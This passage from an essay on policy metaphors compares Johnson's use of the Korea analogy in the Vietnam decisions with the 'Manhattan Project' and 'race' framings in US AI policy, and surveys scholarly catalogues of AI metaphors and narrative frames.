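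Sceptics suspect that Johnson made his choice first and turned to the Korean War as a precedent afterwards. They can explain his caution without that comparison. He wanted Congress to pass his domestic programme, which full mobilisation would have endangered, and China's border with North Vietnam made the risk of Chinese intervention obvious.

Four kinds of evidence help to distinguish the explanations:

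| Evidence | If the comparison shaped the decision | If officials added it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | It appears before they settle on a policy | It appears once the policy exists |
| Setting | They use it in private too | They use it mainly in speeches and titles |
| Details | The policy copies particular features of the precedent | Little carries over except the name |
| Opponents | Colleagues argue against it in private | Colleagues ignore it |

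In the Vietnam case, the setting and the opponents' arguments both suggest that the Korea analogy was more than public rhetoric. In a private meeting in July 1965, the army's chief of staff told Johnson that he did not expect China to enter the war, and Johnson answered that General MacArthur hadn't expected it in Korea either. Nobody at the meeting was trying to persuade the public, and Johnson was using the analogy to question his general's advice. Ball had written a secret memorandum in 1964 with a section on why South Vietnam was not Korea. He would have had little reason to include that section if his colleagues mentioned Korea only in speeches. The evidence from dates is weaker, because many of these men had opposed communist expansion in Asia for years before 1965.

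### Following the words "Manhattan Project"

Applying the same test to AI means tracing the phrase "Manhattan Project" through American policy. It appears in the congressional commission's proposal of November 2024, energy secretary Chris Wright's April 2025 announcement about data centres on federal land, and the Genesis Mission order of November 2025.

The dates suggest that the comparison did not start either of the Energy Department's projects. On 14 January 2025, before Wright took office, President Biden ordered the department to look for data-centre sites on federal land. In July 2024 the department had proposed a programme called FASST, which would have used its laboratories' data and supercomputers to build AI for science, so much of the Genesis Mission was already planned under the previous administration.

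The policy details also suggest that the analogy doesn't guide officials. If it did, it should lead to broadly similar policies each time they use it, but "Manhattan Project" has described contracts to build AGI, leases of land and a platform for scientists. Neither of the Energy Department's projects copied the wartime project's single military command, secrecy or guaranteed money. The commission came closer when it asked for the highest government priority for AI supplies, much like the top priority rating General Groves obtained for the bomb in 1942. But such ratings are now a standard tool of defence policy, so the commissioners may not have got the idea from Groves.

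On this evidence, the comparison was used to present both of the Energy Department's projects but didn't shape them, and it may have influenced the commission a little. This conclusion is provisional because Khong could read the minutes of private meetings, while historians may wait decades for those from 2025. Even a comparison used only for presentation can matter later, since a grand name might help a project win money from Congress. A legislator who changed a vote because of the name would be good evidence of that.

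The word "race" is harder to judge because politicians have used it about AI for much longer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how leading AI companies adopted the language of national security when the government asked for advice on its AI plan. At a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", one argument was that America should beat China through innovation and not burden developers with "European-style regulations". In July 2025 the White House published the plan as *Winning the Race*.

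Yet the administration had already made its most important decision against regulation. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. About a week before *Winning the Race* appeared, the government told the chipmaker Nvidia that it could resume selling one of its AI chips to China. Officials argued that this would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That may be a sensible commercial strategy, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that China is a rival in a race for superintelligence. Companies also had an obvious reason to use language that officials liked.

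### Five places where a metaphor can act

A comparison can affect policy without changing a president's mind. In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (LawAI, 2023), Matthijs Maas identifies five stages at which metaphors may influence what happens to a technology.

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Invention and investment | The phrase "computer on wheels" helped to keep engineers interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its own |
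| Research on effects | Comparing software with legal texts drew legal scholars into studying it |
| The political agenda | Vivid accounts of injuries helped campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers, but similar campaigns against "killer robots" have had less success |
| Policymaking | Calling AI a "product" suggests product-safety law, which may miss dangers that arise during development |
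| Legislation and court cases | Artists suing over image generators call them collage tools, while others compare them with an inspector who measures paintings |

The court example shows most clearly how a metaphor could change an outcome. A collage contains pieces of other people's work, so a judge who accepts that comparison is closer to finding that the company copied them. The comparison to an inspector who only takes measurements makes that finding less likely, because measuring something doesn't copy it. Lawyers on each side have to defend their comparison, and the judge may explain in writing why one is better, so a court case can provide much better evidence of a metaphor's influence than a politician's speech does.

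Maas groups the 55 analogies in his catalogue by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what effects it has. Nuclear weapons are an example of a "critical strategic asset", a comparison that draws attention to rivalry between states and the spread of the technology. The entries closest to the chemical industry describe AI as a pollutant, either of the environment or of society. Alchemy is not on the list. Maas does not rank the analogies or measure their influence, and many of his examples rely on scholars' arguments that a metaphor mattered.

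One of his examples from internet policy is fairly well supported by Khong's kind of evidence. The American armed forces came to describe "cyberspace" as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. LawAI connects this idea with a larger military role in computer security and the creation of US Cyber Command. The dates fit, because the Pentagon's military strategy already listed cyberspace among these domains in 2004, and the defence secretary ordered the new command in 2009. A separate command is also what one would expect for a separate domain of war. But a rival explanation is that the military was responding to a 2008 attack, in which malicious software got into its classified networks and which officials later called a turning point. The metaphor probably influenced the form of the response more than the decision to respond.

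### War, race and journey

To track comparisons across many documents, researchers need a consistent way to label them. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) proposes a set of 49 "narrative frames" for debates about AI. Stone derived them by sorting 685 metaphors from an existing database into themes and comparing these with the themes in 82 earlier studies of political language.

Stone's scheme separates war from race, two frames that AI debates often combine. A war frame has an enemy, high stakes and gains for one side that are losses for the other. A race frame has competitors, rules and a finish line, and it makes speed seem more important than what happens afterwards. An "arms race" mixes the two. The distinction is useful because the frames suggest different policies. A country at war may want to attack its enemy's data centres, which a competitor doesn't need to do to win a race. Stone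 thinks both frames can also do some good, since a war frame can convey urgency and a race frame can encourage people to keep to agreed rules.

Stone's method classifies frames but does not test how they affect readers. He acknowledges that other researchers still need to check whether they would label the same passages the same way. This is a serious difficulty because one of his examples of a war frame is the phrase "Deploying AI Safety", and programmers talk about deploying software every day without thinking of soldiers. A researcher who counted every such use would find war frames throughout the AI industry.

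Common AI safety terms also contain comparisons that researchers have not studied much. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* lists "guardrails" and "alignment" among the gaps in research. It quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, on a headline in which the head of Anthropic warned that AI without guardrails could be on a dangerous path. Stilgoe asked whether it might be better to take a different path. The word "guardrails" suggests that the road is the right one and only needs protection at the edges, which people who want to halt the research dispute.
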